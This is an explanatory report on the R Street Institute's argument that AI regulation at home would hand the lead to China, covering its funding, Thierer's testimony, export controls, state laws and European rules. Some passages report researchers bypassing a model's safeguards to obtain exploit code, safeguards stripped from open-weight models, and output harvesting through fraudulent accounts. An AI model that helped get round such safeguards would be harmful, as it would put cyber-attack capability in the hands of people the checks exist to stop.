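# The R Street Institute's argument that regulating AI at home would hand the lead to China

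## R Street and how China entered its case on AI policy

The R Street Institute is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that argues for free markets and limited government. Its staff work on insurance, energy, criminal justice, elections and technology. Its scholars oppose most laws that would put conditions on artificial intelligence (AI) systems before anyone has come to harm. One of their main arguments is that such laws would slow American developers and let Chinese ones take the lead. The argument's main author is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow who testifies regularly before Congress and state legislatures.

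### The institute and its funding

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market think tank, founded R Street on June 1, 2012, according to its *About R Street* page. Eli Lehrer, now R Street's president, ran Heartland's finance and insurance program, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Eli Lehrer* (2025). He left with his entire unit after Heartland put up a billboard linking climate activists to the Unabomber. R Street started with five employees and about $700,000 a year, and now has about 80 employees. The tax filings on ProPublica's *R Street Institute* page show revenue of $15.1 million and expenses of $14.5 million in 2024. In 2023, revenue had dropped to $11.0 million, and R Street ran a $3.2 million deficit.

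Contributions made up 99.2% of R Street's 2024 revenue. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that roughly half of its support comes from foundations and half from corporations. R Street says it accepts no government funding, although it took a federally backed pandemic loan in 2020. It links to its tax filings, but the public versions need not name donors, so outsiders learn who funds it mostly from donors who disclose their own giving. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *R Street Institute* (2025) records a two-year grant for general support, with a description that focuses on election work. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists R Street among the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from the company's US policy team.

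Google lists R Street among hundreds of organizations it funds, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress, which are not close to R Street ideologically. The list shows that R Street takes money from at least one company with a direct stake in AI rules, but not how much or for what work. In its annual impact report, R Street Institute (2025) concedes that no research organization is entirely free from outside influence, but says its internal procedures leave scholars in charge of the research agenda.

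Thierer's views, at any rate, are older than his job. He joined R Street in 2022 after 12 years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and had earlier worked at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, according to the R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer* biography. Thierer's own running list of his AI writing includes a 2014 essay against a federal robotics commission. (Mercatus and Cato are on Google's 2025 list too, so the early date does not by itself settle questions about corporate money.)

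### Two policy defaults

Thierer calls his general position "permissionless innovation," which is also the title of his best-known book on the subject. Under this policy default, people may build and release new technology without prior approval, and the law deals with harms afterwards. The opposite default, the precautionary principle, holds a technology back until its developer or a regulator has shown it to be safe.

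Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers medical questions. Under permissionless innovation, the company releases it, and courts and consumer protection agencies step in if it misleads or injures customers. Under the precautionary principle, the company must first produce evidence that the chatbot is safe, and it may need a license. Rules that apply before release are called ex ante, and rules that penalize harm after it happens are called ex post.

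Permissionless innovation is still subject to law. In testimony to a House Oversight subcommittee in March 2024, Thierer pointed to fraud law, consumer protection and some agencies' power to recall products, and suggested more money for enforcement where agencies need it. He objected to treating new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent." His main evidence was the history of online commerce, which a Republican Congress and the Clinton administration left largely free of prior approval in the 1990s. By early 2024, the United States was home to 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies. That correlation has several possible causes, and in the same submission Thierer also credited skilled immigrants and global investors with the growth of online commerce.

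### The argument as a chain

The China argument appears in many testimonies and essays. The numbered version below is a reconstruction, because Thierer does not lay the argument out as a formal proof.

1. Leadership in AI brings a country economic, military and cultural power.
2. China is close enough to the United States to take that leadership.
3. Containing China, for example with limits on chip exports, will not keep the United States ahead.
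4. Ex ante rules at home slow American developers.
5. China will not restrain itself in return.

Therefore the United States should reject such rules.

The first two claims establish what is at stake. The claim about containment rules out one way to have both rules and a lead, which is to regulate at home while holding China back. The claim about Chinese restraint rules out another, which is for both countries to slow down together. The argument depends most on the fourth claim, because without it nothing about China would be a reason to reject a domestic rule.

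Even if all five are true, the conclusion follows only if the slowdown is large enough to change who leads and the loss outweighs the harm the rules would have prevented. A rule that slows developers could delay them by two weeks or by two years. Thierer's fullest statement of the argument, his testimony of April 2025, contains no estimate of how large the slowdown would be or how the loss would compare with the harm prevented.

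R Street would oppose most of these rules even if China did not exist. Thierer argues separately that they would delay medical advances and economic growth at home, and refuting the argument about China would not answer that objection.

### China's growing weight, 2022 to 2024

Thierer was writing about China before the current AI boom was fully under way, publishing "America Won't Beat China by Becoming China" in *National Review* in December 2022. For the next two years, though, he used Europe as the contrast more often. Among the pre-2025 titles on his running list, five name Europe, the EU or its officials, and one names China. Three titles from the first months of 2025 name China. The count is rough (the list omits the *National Review* article, for example), but the testimonies show the same shift.

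The March 2024 hearing was about President Biden's executive order on AI, and Thierer spoke mostly about the order and the need for a national framework. He raised China in the second of his three points, as a reason why a strong technology base matters. If a Chinese company had launched a major generative AI model before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, he said, it would have been a "Sputnik moment" for America, a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957. Luckily, he said, other countries had instead been left wondering how America had raced ahead.

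Thierer (2024) repeated the hypothetical before Congress's Joint Economic Committee on June 4. "Luckily, U.S. AI innovators are still in the lead," he told the committee, a more guarded phrase than the one he later remembered using. The section on geopolitics fills only one page of the 25-page submission, compared with sixteen for the appendices on economic growth and medicine, but it already contains most of the later argument. Thierer cites China's talent, data and resources, and its goal of leading the world in advanced computation by 2030. He ends by warning that "China wins" if "fear-based policies" impede American AI.

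### The DeepSeek essays

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. (R Street usually says "open source.") A week later, US stocks lost about $1 trillion, $589 billion of it from the chip designer Nvidia, and some market watchers blamed R1. Thierer responded with three essays under the title "Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment."

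Part 1, dated February 3, is about national power. Thierer describes AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, spreads into almost every sector, and as dual-use, with civilian and military applications. He says it strengthens a country directly, through autonomous systems for attack and defense, and indirectly, because a strong technology base gives a country's institutions and values more influence abroad. He draws on *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a 2024 book by Jeffrey Ding about how the spread of such technologies increases growth and power. Ding's work is somewhat awkward support for a race to the frontier, because if power comes from spread, how widely a country's firms use AI may matter more than which country has the best model in a given month.

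Part 2, dated February 7, is about culture. Thierer argues that American film and television carried American values around the world in the twentieth century, and that the world would have been worse off if Soviet censorship had reached further. He grants that nobody can measure this influence. He sees AI as the next such medium, and a more powerful one.

The third essay, the R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, is about American politics. Thierer asks the left to give up "fear-based rhetoric" and the right to stop attacking large technology companies and soften its position on skilled immigration. He calls the growing patchwork of state and local AI laws perhaps the greatest policy threat to American AI. When he appended the essays to his April testimony, this one was labeled "Part 2" and dated February 7. The February 18 date in Thierer's list must be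 right, because he refers in the essay to Vice President JD Vance's Paris speech of "last week," and Vance spoke on February 11.

Across the essays and the testimony, Thierer (2025) also describes what the Chinese state is trying to do, starting with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017. The plan aimed to reach a world-leading level by 2025 and to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Thierer writes that the Chinese Communist Party pursues these goals by supporting national champions through industrial policy, and also through intellectual property theft and industrial espionage. Abroad, China invests in telecommunications and digital systems, especially in poorer countries, through the Digital Silk Road, the technology arm of its Belt and Road infrastructure program. Cheap Chinese hardware and software are attractive in those countries,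 and Thierer fears that surveillance and censorship come with them. He cites R1 as an example of a product that conveys values, because DeepSeek built it to exclude content that would violate party directives.

These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. The 2017 plan is a public document, and its goals are not in dispute. For theft and the Digital Silk Road, Thierer relies on a House committee report and American think tanks, and he offers no case in which theft produced a leading Chinese model. He also tells Congress that industrial policy "gimmicks" will not work for America, yet he presents a Chinese strategy built partly on industrial policy as a formidable threat. He could resolve this tension by crediting China's firms rather than its planners, and the third essay comes close to doing so when it praises Chinese developers for fast, low-cost engineering. But then the 2017 plan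 would be weaker evidence of who will win than Thierer suggests.

### The testimony of April 8, 2025

Thierer made these arguments at a House Science subcommittee hearing titled "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive." He opened by admitting that he was "as stunned as all of you" at how fast China had caught up. He recalled that ten months earlier he had called America lucky that its innovators were "firmly in the driver's seat." Since then, his worst fears had come true, and the Sputnik moment he had twice described as hypothetical had arrived.

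Thierer went on to list a new version of Alibaba's Qwen model, Tencent's T1, and an AI agent from the startup Manus, which all followed R1 within about two months. He was less careful here than he had been in February. In the third essay, he attributed to Alibaba the claim that Qwen surpassed DeepSeek's model. In the testimony, he stated as fact that Qwen "outperformed R1," and his footnote cited a Reuters story about a comparison with V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. His broader point still holds, since several Chinese companies plainly had competitive systems.

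Thierer drew three lessons, each phrased as something China understands. AI is the most important general-purpose and dual-use technology of the era, so it drives both economic growth and national security. It is also the most important information technology of modern times, with the potential to shape cultural values and speech policies worldwide. And rapid, widespread adoption serves both ends, which is why China is flooding the market with cheap and effective systems. Trade restrictions would not bottle up Chinese AI, he said, and copying China would not beat it. America's core advantage was freedom, and he proposed eight steps to use it:

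1. Embrace open-source AI and let it spread globally.
2. Ensure diverse, competitive energy markets.
3. Attract the world's best data scientists and engineers.
4. Keep copyright and data privacy policies balanced.
5. Write a national framework that overrides, or puts a moratorium on, the almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals then pending.
6. Require federal agencies to check whether their existing policies hamper AI.
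7. Give agencies the resources and training to handle new AI problems, especially in cybersecurity.
8. Defend free speech in the age of algorithms.

Only the national framework and the agency review deal directly with AI regulation. Energy supply and immigration are separate issues, and if they matter as much as their place on the list implies, the United States could accept some ex ante rules and still gain ground by building power plants and issuing more visas.

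Thierer closed with almost the same words as in 2024, warning that America must not let fear-based policies impede its AI, "or else China wins." In June 2024, with America ahead, he had asked for a moratorium, federal preemption of state laws, an agency review and openness to foreign talent. In April 2025, with China level, he asked for all of these again and added some more. This is consistent, since a country has reason to compete hard whether it is ahead or level. But because he gave much the same advice in both cases, we can't judge it by the size of the gap. DeepSeek's rise is also weaker evidence for his argument than it seems. China caught up with an America that had no comprehensive AI statute, when most of the state measures Thierer feared were still only bills. R1 shows that China can catch up with a lightly regulated rival, but it doesn't show whether regulation would have helped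 China catch up faster.

Thierer qualified some of his views when members questioned him, according to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*. He said nobody could verify DeepSeek's stated development figures from public data. He called the threat from Chinese apps collecting data about Americans real but wanted more research. He did not oppose every state initiative, and praised Utah for studying the issue, examining its existing rules and setting up a regulatory sandbox for experiments. His "nightmare scenario" was the United States ceding AI to illiberal countries and letting their models dominate globally. When Brian Babin, the full committee's chairman, asked whether investment or permissive regulation mattered more, Thierer said both were necessary but that permissionless innovation drives the investment.

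The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, was just as alarmed by DeepSeek. She said research security and targeted export controls were necessary but not enough, and that winning would take support for scientific advancement through infrastructure, institutions and, above all, people.

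## How close China is, and why R Street prefers competition to containment

Thierer told Congress in April 2025 that China had caught up. Whether that is true depends on the measure. A country can match its rival's best model and still lack the chips to run it for many users, or trail by several months and win customers on price.

### Capability

Analysts often describe the gap as a lag, the time it takes a Chinese model to match an American model's performance. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the lag between frontier models has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to about two or three. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key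 to Global AI Safety*. The institute compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They cite an American developer's report from September that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Five months before the developer's report, Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release because it considered the model too dangerous.

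The chairmen conclude that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in critical areas of national security. But a five-month gap is only slightly shorter, and it is within the range the British institute had already given. The kind of capability matters more than the one-month difference, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

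The estimates differ partly because they cover different skills. They also depend on which American models they include. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so an April comparison of generally available models would have left it out and made the gap look smaller.

None of these estimates puts China ahead. The chairmen write that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. Training one model on the outputs of another, called distillation, can keep a developer close behind the leader but probably won't help it take the lead, which is one reason to doubt that the gap will close entirely. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on distillation, rules that slowed American developers would also slow the Chinese developers who copy them, which would weaken R Street's argument.

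That extent is unclear. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, thought it likely that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. But *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (Ball, 2025) also credited DeepSeek's researchers with finding their own version of the method that teaches a model to reason at length.

### Price, computing power and adoption

Chinese developers have a clear advantage on price. By Ball's figures, OpenAI's comparable model cost users 27 times as much as R1. Zhipu's GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, according to Mark Dalton's July 2026 R Street essay *Model Panic*. Some of this advantage may be temporary. The chairmen report that leading Chinese developers are losing large sums even with state investment and subsidized computing, and that new licenses require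 some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The United States has its clearest lead in computing power. In FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), analysts Craig Singleton and Ryan Fedasiuk argued that it and its allies still control the choke points in advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Smuggling makes China's chip supply hard to estimate. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that over a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022, and an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

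Chinese open-weight models have done best in adoption. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to the Asia Society, Chinese models were four of the six most used in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a single service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's ranking leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it is a poor guide to the whole market.

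The House Homeland Security Committee's investigation looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. It found that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on US-based infrastructure, and one assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This kind of adoption extends China's reach and may later give it leverage, but neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

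The claim that China has "caught up" is roughly right for price and open-weight models, exaggerated for frontier models, and wrong for computing power. The gap is still small enough to support R Street's argument, since a rival a few months behind could plausibly take the lead if the leader stopped for a year.

### Why R Street rejects containment

Thierer does not think the United States can hold China back. At the April 2025 hearing, he acknowledged that export controls had had some effect but said they "do not solve the underlying problem," according to the R Street Institute's *US must boost AI funding to vie with China*. He thinks the controls can at most delay China, and that they may speed up the growth of its chip industry by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips.

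Some evidence supports the second point. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip had already reached 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, and that China was investing heavily in MindSpore, a software framework tuned for Huawei's chips. China's government might have funded both without any American controls, so it is hard to estimate how much the controls spurred these efforts.

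Thierer doesn't favor subsidies either, because he regards them as copying Beijing. He would rather rely on strengths China finds hard to copy, above all America's appeal to skilled immigrants and its tradition of openly shared software. Dalton also defends openness, arguing that American software came to dominate because anyone could inspect it and build on it. The open-source operating system Linux, for example, runs more than 96% of the world's top million servers.

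This reasoning counts against much of the right as well as the left. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would ban trade in AI technology with China, joint AI research, and American investment in Chinese AI. Gupta and Reddie, who are not at R Street, point out that basic tools such as PyTorch, which most AI developers use to build neural networks, contain code from Chinese contributors. They also found that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while only 10% of Chinese ones have an American co-author. On those numbers, a ban on collaboration would disrupt a larger share of American research than Chinese.

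Thierer's advice to conservatives on technology companies and immigration follows from the same premises. If private companies and foreign talent keep America ahead, then punishing the companies and turning away the talent would help China, just as a bad safety law would.

Many Republicans have moved the other way on chips. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes growing anger at Nvidia in both parties. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) write for the conservative American Enterprise Institute that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

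### The case for chip controls

A week after R1 came out, Ball made the main argument against the idea that it had discredited export controls. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, which were designed to fall just within the 2022 limits and were nearly as good as the chips American developers used. The government closed that loophole in 2023. R1 was therefore a product of the flawed first version of the controls, not a test of whether the corrected version worked.

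Ball also argued that the controls were meant to deny China an AI computing ecosystem, and were never likely to stop one company from building one good model. A model produces economic and military benefits when it serves millions or billions of people, which takes many chips. On this view, China can match a benchmark score and still fall behind if it lacks the chips to run its models at that scale.

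Ball agreed with Thierer on most other issues, including the danger of a patchwork of state laws and the value of American open-weight models. So a person can support chip controls and oppose most domestic rules. But anyone who thinks the controls work also has to accept that the United States has some margin over China, which makes R Street's argument less urgent.

The record since January 2025 is mixed. Ball thought the gap could widen as Nvidia's next generation of chips reached American data centers. The Asia Society estimates that it narrowed, even as Washington tightened the rules. This supports Thierer's view, and so does Zhipu's success in building its model while on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions.

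But the controls have leaked badly. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in June, said recent news suggested that vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. One federal indictment alone concerned more than $2.5 billion in diverted Nvidia servers. If China closed the gap with smuggled chips and harvested outputs, that could be a reason to enforce the controls better. The sums involved also suggest that Chinese demand for the chips is strong and that computing power therefore still matters.

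The adoption of Chinese models complicates both sides' arguments. Open-weight models can run on other people's hardware, so China can gain users without owning the chips that serve them. But when Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, much of the productivity gain goes to an American company. Ball's argument was about who gets that gain, which download counts do not measure.

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) takes a position between the two. He argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting leadership, so the United States should pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. If he is right, controls are more useful than Thierer allows, because a delay matters when the lead is measured in months.

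### The Chip Security Act

R Street renewed its case against chip controls in the fall of 2026. In Dalton (2026), *The Export Control Cascade—Part 1*, the complaint is that each control creates problems that Congress then tries to fix with another. Dalton traces four problems to the Biden-era rules, and each now has its own bill:

- Smugglers move chips to China, so the Chip Security Act would require a way to detect diverted chips.
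- Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, so the Remote Access Security Act would extend controls to the cloud.
- Allied companies sell chipmaking equipment to China, so the MATCH Act would press allies to follow American rules.
- Presidents change the rules on their own, so the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress oversight of export licenses.

All the bills except the cloud bill had gone into a package of amendments to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Dalton objects that they will get too little scrutiny there.

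The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) deals with one way to track a chip, in which servers at known locations send it a signal and estimate its distance from how long the reply takes. A worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 such servers. It would also need a network path into a sealed part of the chip that protects data, and Dalton warns that attackers could use that path. Attackers could also flood the servers with traffic or tamper with the reply times, and smugglers could keep chips in places where the estimates are ambiguous.

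These are serious engineering objections, but they apply to only one of the methods the bill allows. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March also accepts periodic on-site audits, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), and the Commerce Department would choose the method. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak because inspectors who come on a schedule give smugglers time to move the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips, since officials could approve sales without fearing that the chips would end up in China. R Street ought to answer this argument, given how much it wants the world to run on American technology.

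### The June 2026 shutdown

R Street's best recent example concerns software. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for a few partners working on cyber defense. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

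The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check it. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government restored some American organizations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

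The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied the order to all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether answering a prompt counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives the model.

In the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026), Dalton argued that export controls work only where there are physical choke points. He said that a cloud service has none, and wrote, "You cannot geofence a foreign-born engineer sitting in your San Francisco office." The point is sound, but chips have serial numbers and shipping addresses, so by that test, chip controls look more workable than R Street usually allows.

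Zhipu released GLM 5.2 on June 13, one day after the order, and its founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models." In *Model Panic*, published in July, Dalton argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and showed the world that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. He writes that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will not commit to a technology that officials can turn off.

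The dates alone are weak evidence. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 a.m. on June 13, Beijing time, and Zhipu must have finished its model well before then. To show a lasting loss, Dalton would need figures on customers who left Anthropic during those 18 days and stayed away, and he offers none. American companies were also adopting Chinese models before the shutdown. The House committees opened their investigation in April and found that companies chose these models for cost, customization and performance.

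The kill-switch argument is better, because foreign buyers can worry about losing access next time even if they didn't lose it in June. Nobody can remotely switch off a model that a company has downloaded and runs itself. Dalton adds that Beijing may also restrict overseas access to its best models, which would make American open-weight models more attractive. It is unknown how many buyers worry about losing access.

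The episode also fits R Street's case against containment better than its case against safety rules. The Trump administration used an export control, without warning or a public standard. A rule with published tests and deadlines might do much less harm. Anthropic drew that conclusion and wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warned instead that arbitrary orders would make companies "slow-walk new models," according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026).

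The House chairmen share Dalton's wish for competitive American open-weight models but see the Chinese ones as a danger. The chairmen compare the Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap to install and took a $5 billion program to remove. They also point to attacks on South Korean banks in the fall of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

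R Street's Haiman Wong had argued against bans in February 2025, in a commentary quoted in *Tech companies’ approach to DeepSeek offers promising alternative to restrictions*. Wong preferred Microsoft's approach of running R1 in a controlled, monitored environment, and noted that American restrictions do little to limit a model's use abroad once its weights are public. That is true of the attacker in South Korea, but it does not address the chairmen's other worry, that a Chinese model inside an American company's systems may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

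## How licensing, state laws and European-style rules are said to cost the lead

R Street's claim that domestic rules slow American developers could be right even if its view of chip controls is wrong. Thierer and his co-authors make this claim about licensing, state laws and European-style rules, and describe a different kind of damage from each.

### Licensing

Licensing would require a developer to get government approval before building or releasing an AI system. Senators discussed it for powerful models at a Judiciary Committee hearing on May 16, 2023, where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invited regulation. Thierer and Neil Chilson responded within weeks in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. (The Federalist Society, which lists the essay under June 5, names the two as its authors.)

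R Street doubted that a new AI agency would have any special expertise. AI is a general form of computing, so judging its use in transportation takes different knowledge from judging its use in music, and existing agencies already know their own fields. An agency with power over every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator." R Street also expected regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Established companies would help write the rules and benefit from any rule that cost newcomers more. Finally, R Street argued that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a formal audit could be out of date before anyone approved it.

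Only the point about speed has much to do with which country leads, and Thierer and Chilson never mention China. They warn more generally of stagnation and of developers moving to other jurisdictions.

The objection about expertise works well against an agency for all of AI, but less well against a license for a handful of frontier models. Markus Anderljung and colleagues described such a license in a paper quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They noted that aviation, banking and drug manufacturing already require licenses. But in *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) found that a simple application of drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly, because regulators would struggle to define the product and nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are. Carpenter and Ezell thought better testing methods could help with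 some of these problems.

The idea later returned under a Republican president. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe," like a drug. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon softened his statement. A sequel to the 2023 essay, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work and trials and says little about how long a license would take. The sequel's better example is the beta blocker propranolol. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure.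 (In this case, the slow regulator was the American one.)

### State laws

Thierer thinks state laws could slow developers even if nobody creates a licensing agency. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told a House working group that state rules would raise compliance costs, discourage new companies and delay product launches. Startups would suffer most, because they can't afford teams of lawyers.

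Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, complain that state bills would add to the burden on companies by using vague terms such as "reasonable care" and by defining "developer", and even AI, differently. They also discuss New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which would have made frontier developers pass an outside inspection every year. If a few other states copied it, they write, companies would need different auditors in different states, each using different measures.

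Thierer also objects that one large state can set the rule for the whole country. In his *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* (2025), delivered on May 21, he warned of pressure from both the "Brussels Effect" of European rules and the "Sacramento Effect" of state ones. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, explained the second effect at a later hearing, according to the House Committee on the Judiciary's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). He said farmers can build new pens to meet California's pork rules, but training a separate frontier model for one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking.

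R Street's complaints that California dictates AI rules for the whole country and that companies face 50 conflicting sets of rules fit together less well than R Street suggests. If every company followed California's strict rules, there would be little confusion. Both problems could exist at once if California set the terms for frontier models while a patchwork of state laws covered software for hiring or lending. But then the patchwork would fall mostly on companies that are not racing China to build the best model.

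Lawmakers from more than 45 states have formed a working group to write a uniform law on AI discrimination, which would remove many of the conflicting definitions. Frazier and Thierer still treat the group's bills as one of the two most troubling kinds, so their deeper objection must be to rules imposed before any harm occurs, whether or not the states agree on them.

### Counting bills and costs

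R Street usually measures the threat by counting bills. Thierer and Chilson counted over 80 state and local measures in 2023. Thierer put the total at 743 for 2024 and at more than 900 for the first three months of 2025. The count passed 1,000 that May, and by August 2026 Thierer was citing 1,800 state bills in a remark to WP Intelligence that R Street reposted.

The 1,000 bills cover very different things. Frazier and Thierer say they admire some, such as proposals to study how government uses AI and a Montana law that protects access to computing. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, told the May hearing that about half of the states' proposals dealt with deepfakes, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026).

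Most bills also fail. The National Conference of State Legislatures counts about 100 measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025, so fewer than one bill in ten passed. Very few of those bind frontier developers. The main exceptions in 2025 were California's SB 53, which requires safety disclosures and protects whistleblowers, and an amended version of the RAISE Act. California's governor vetoed the best-known attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. The number of bills is therefore a poor guide to how much they would slow developers, though two laws can still matter a lot when one comes from the state where most leading developers are based.

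Costs would be a better measure, but R Street offers little evidence about them. Both in May and in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), Thierer cites in footnotes the policy analyst Will Rinehart's essays on what AI laws might cost, but he gives Congress none of Rinehart's figures. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, who also wanted to stop states from regulating AI, told the May hearing that he did not know of good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's AI law.

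Others gave Congress cost figures from other sources. Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, cited a study that put the cost of meeting one requirement of Europe's AI Act at €330,000. Frazier cited research showing that changing a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees for a startup with about $55,000 a month to work with. Either sum could hurt a startup but would be negligible for a company training frontier models.

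Kristen Gonzalez, a New York state senator, made much the same point with legislators from six other states and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, they replied that Frazier and Thierer had not even tried to estimate the costs, and that trillion-dollar companies would easily absorb them. They also expected the race with China to end in something like a tie, because both countries build similar models with similar methods.

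R Street can reasonably answer that even a short delay might decide who is ahead in a near tie, and that the next leading company may now be a startup. Marc Bhargava, an investor at General Catalyst, told the May hearing that America owed its lead to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which few people had heard of in 2022. Kak disagreed about what holds startups back, and said a few large firms already decide who can compete because they control the resources large models need. Neither witness could say how many startups had given up because of a state AI law.

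### The European comparison

European-style rules, modeled on the EU's AI Act, impose detailed preventive duties on companies that build or use AI. Thierer says these rules drive founders and investors away, and he told the September hearing that Europe had committed "technological suicide." Only two of the world's 25 largest digital companies are European.

Supporters of this view have some direct evidence. Bhargava said that European companies in his firm's portfolio had sent material to auditors and waited more than a year for an answer. He also criticized the AI Act for requiring data "free of errors," although the final text requires this only "to the best extent possible." Thierer cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that European businesses spend 40% of their technology budgets on complying with regulations. That figure covers regulation in general, so it doesn't measure the cost of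 AI rules.

The dates are a bigger problem for Thierer's argument. He says Europe and the United States were about level in the early 1990s, and Europe had fallen behind long before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so he has to blame older European rules. But the best known of these, the privacy law GDPR, took effect only in 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant.

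The legal scholar Anu Bradford instead attributes Europe's weakness mainly to fragmented markets, scarce capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting talent. Members placed her article making this case, "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation," in the record of the May hearing, where Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a similar argument. Bhargava agreed that many factors had held Europe back but insisted that regulation was one of them. That is probably fair, but it is a much weaker claim than Thierer's.

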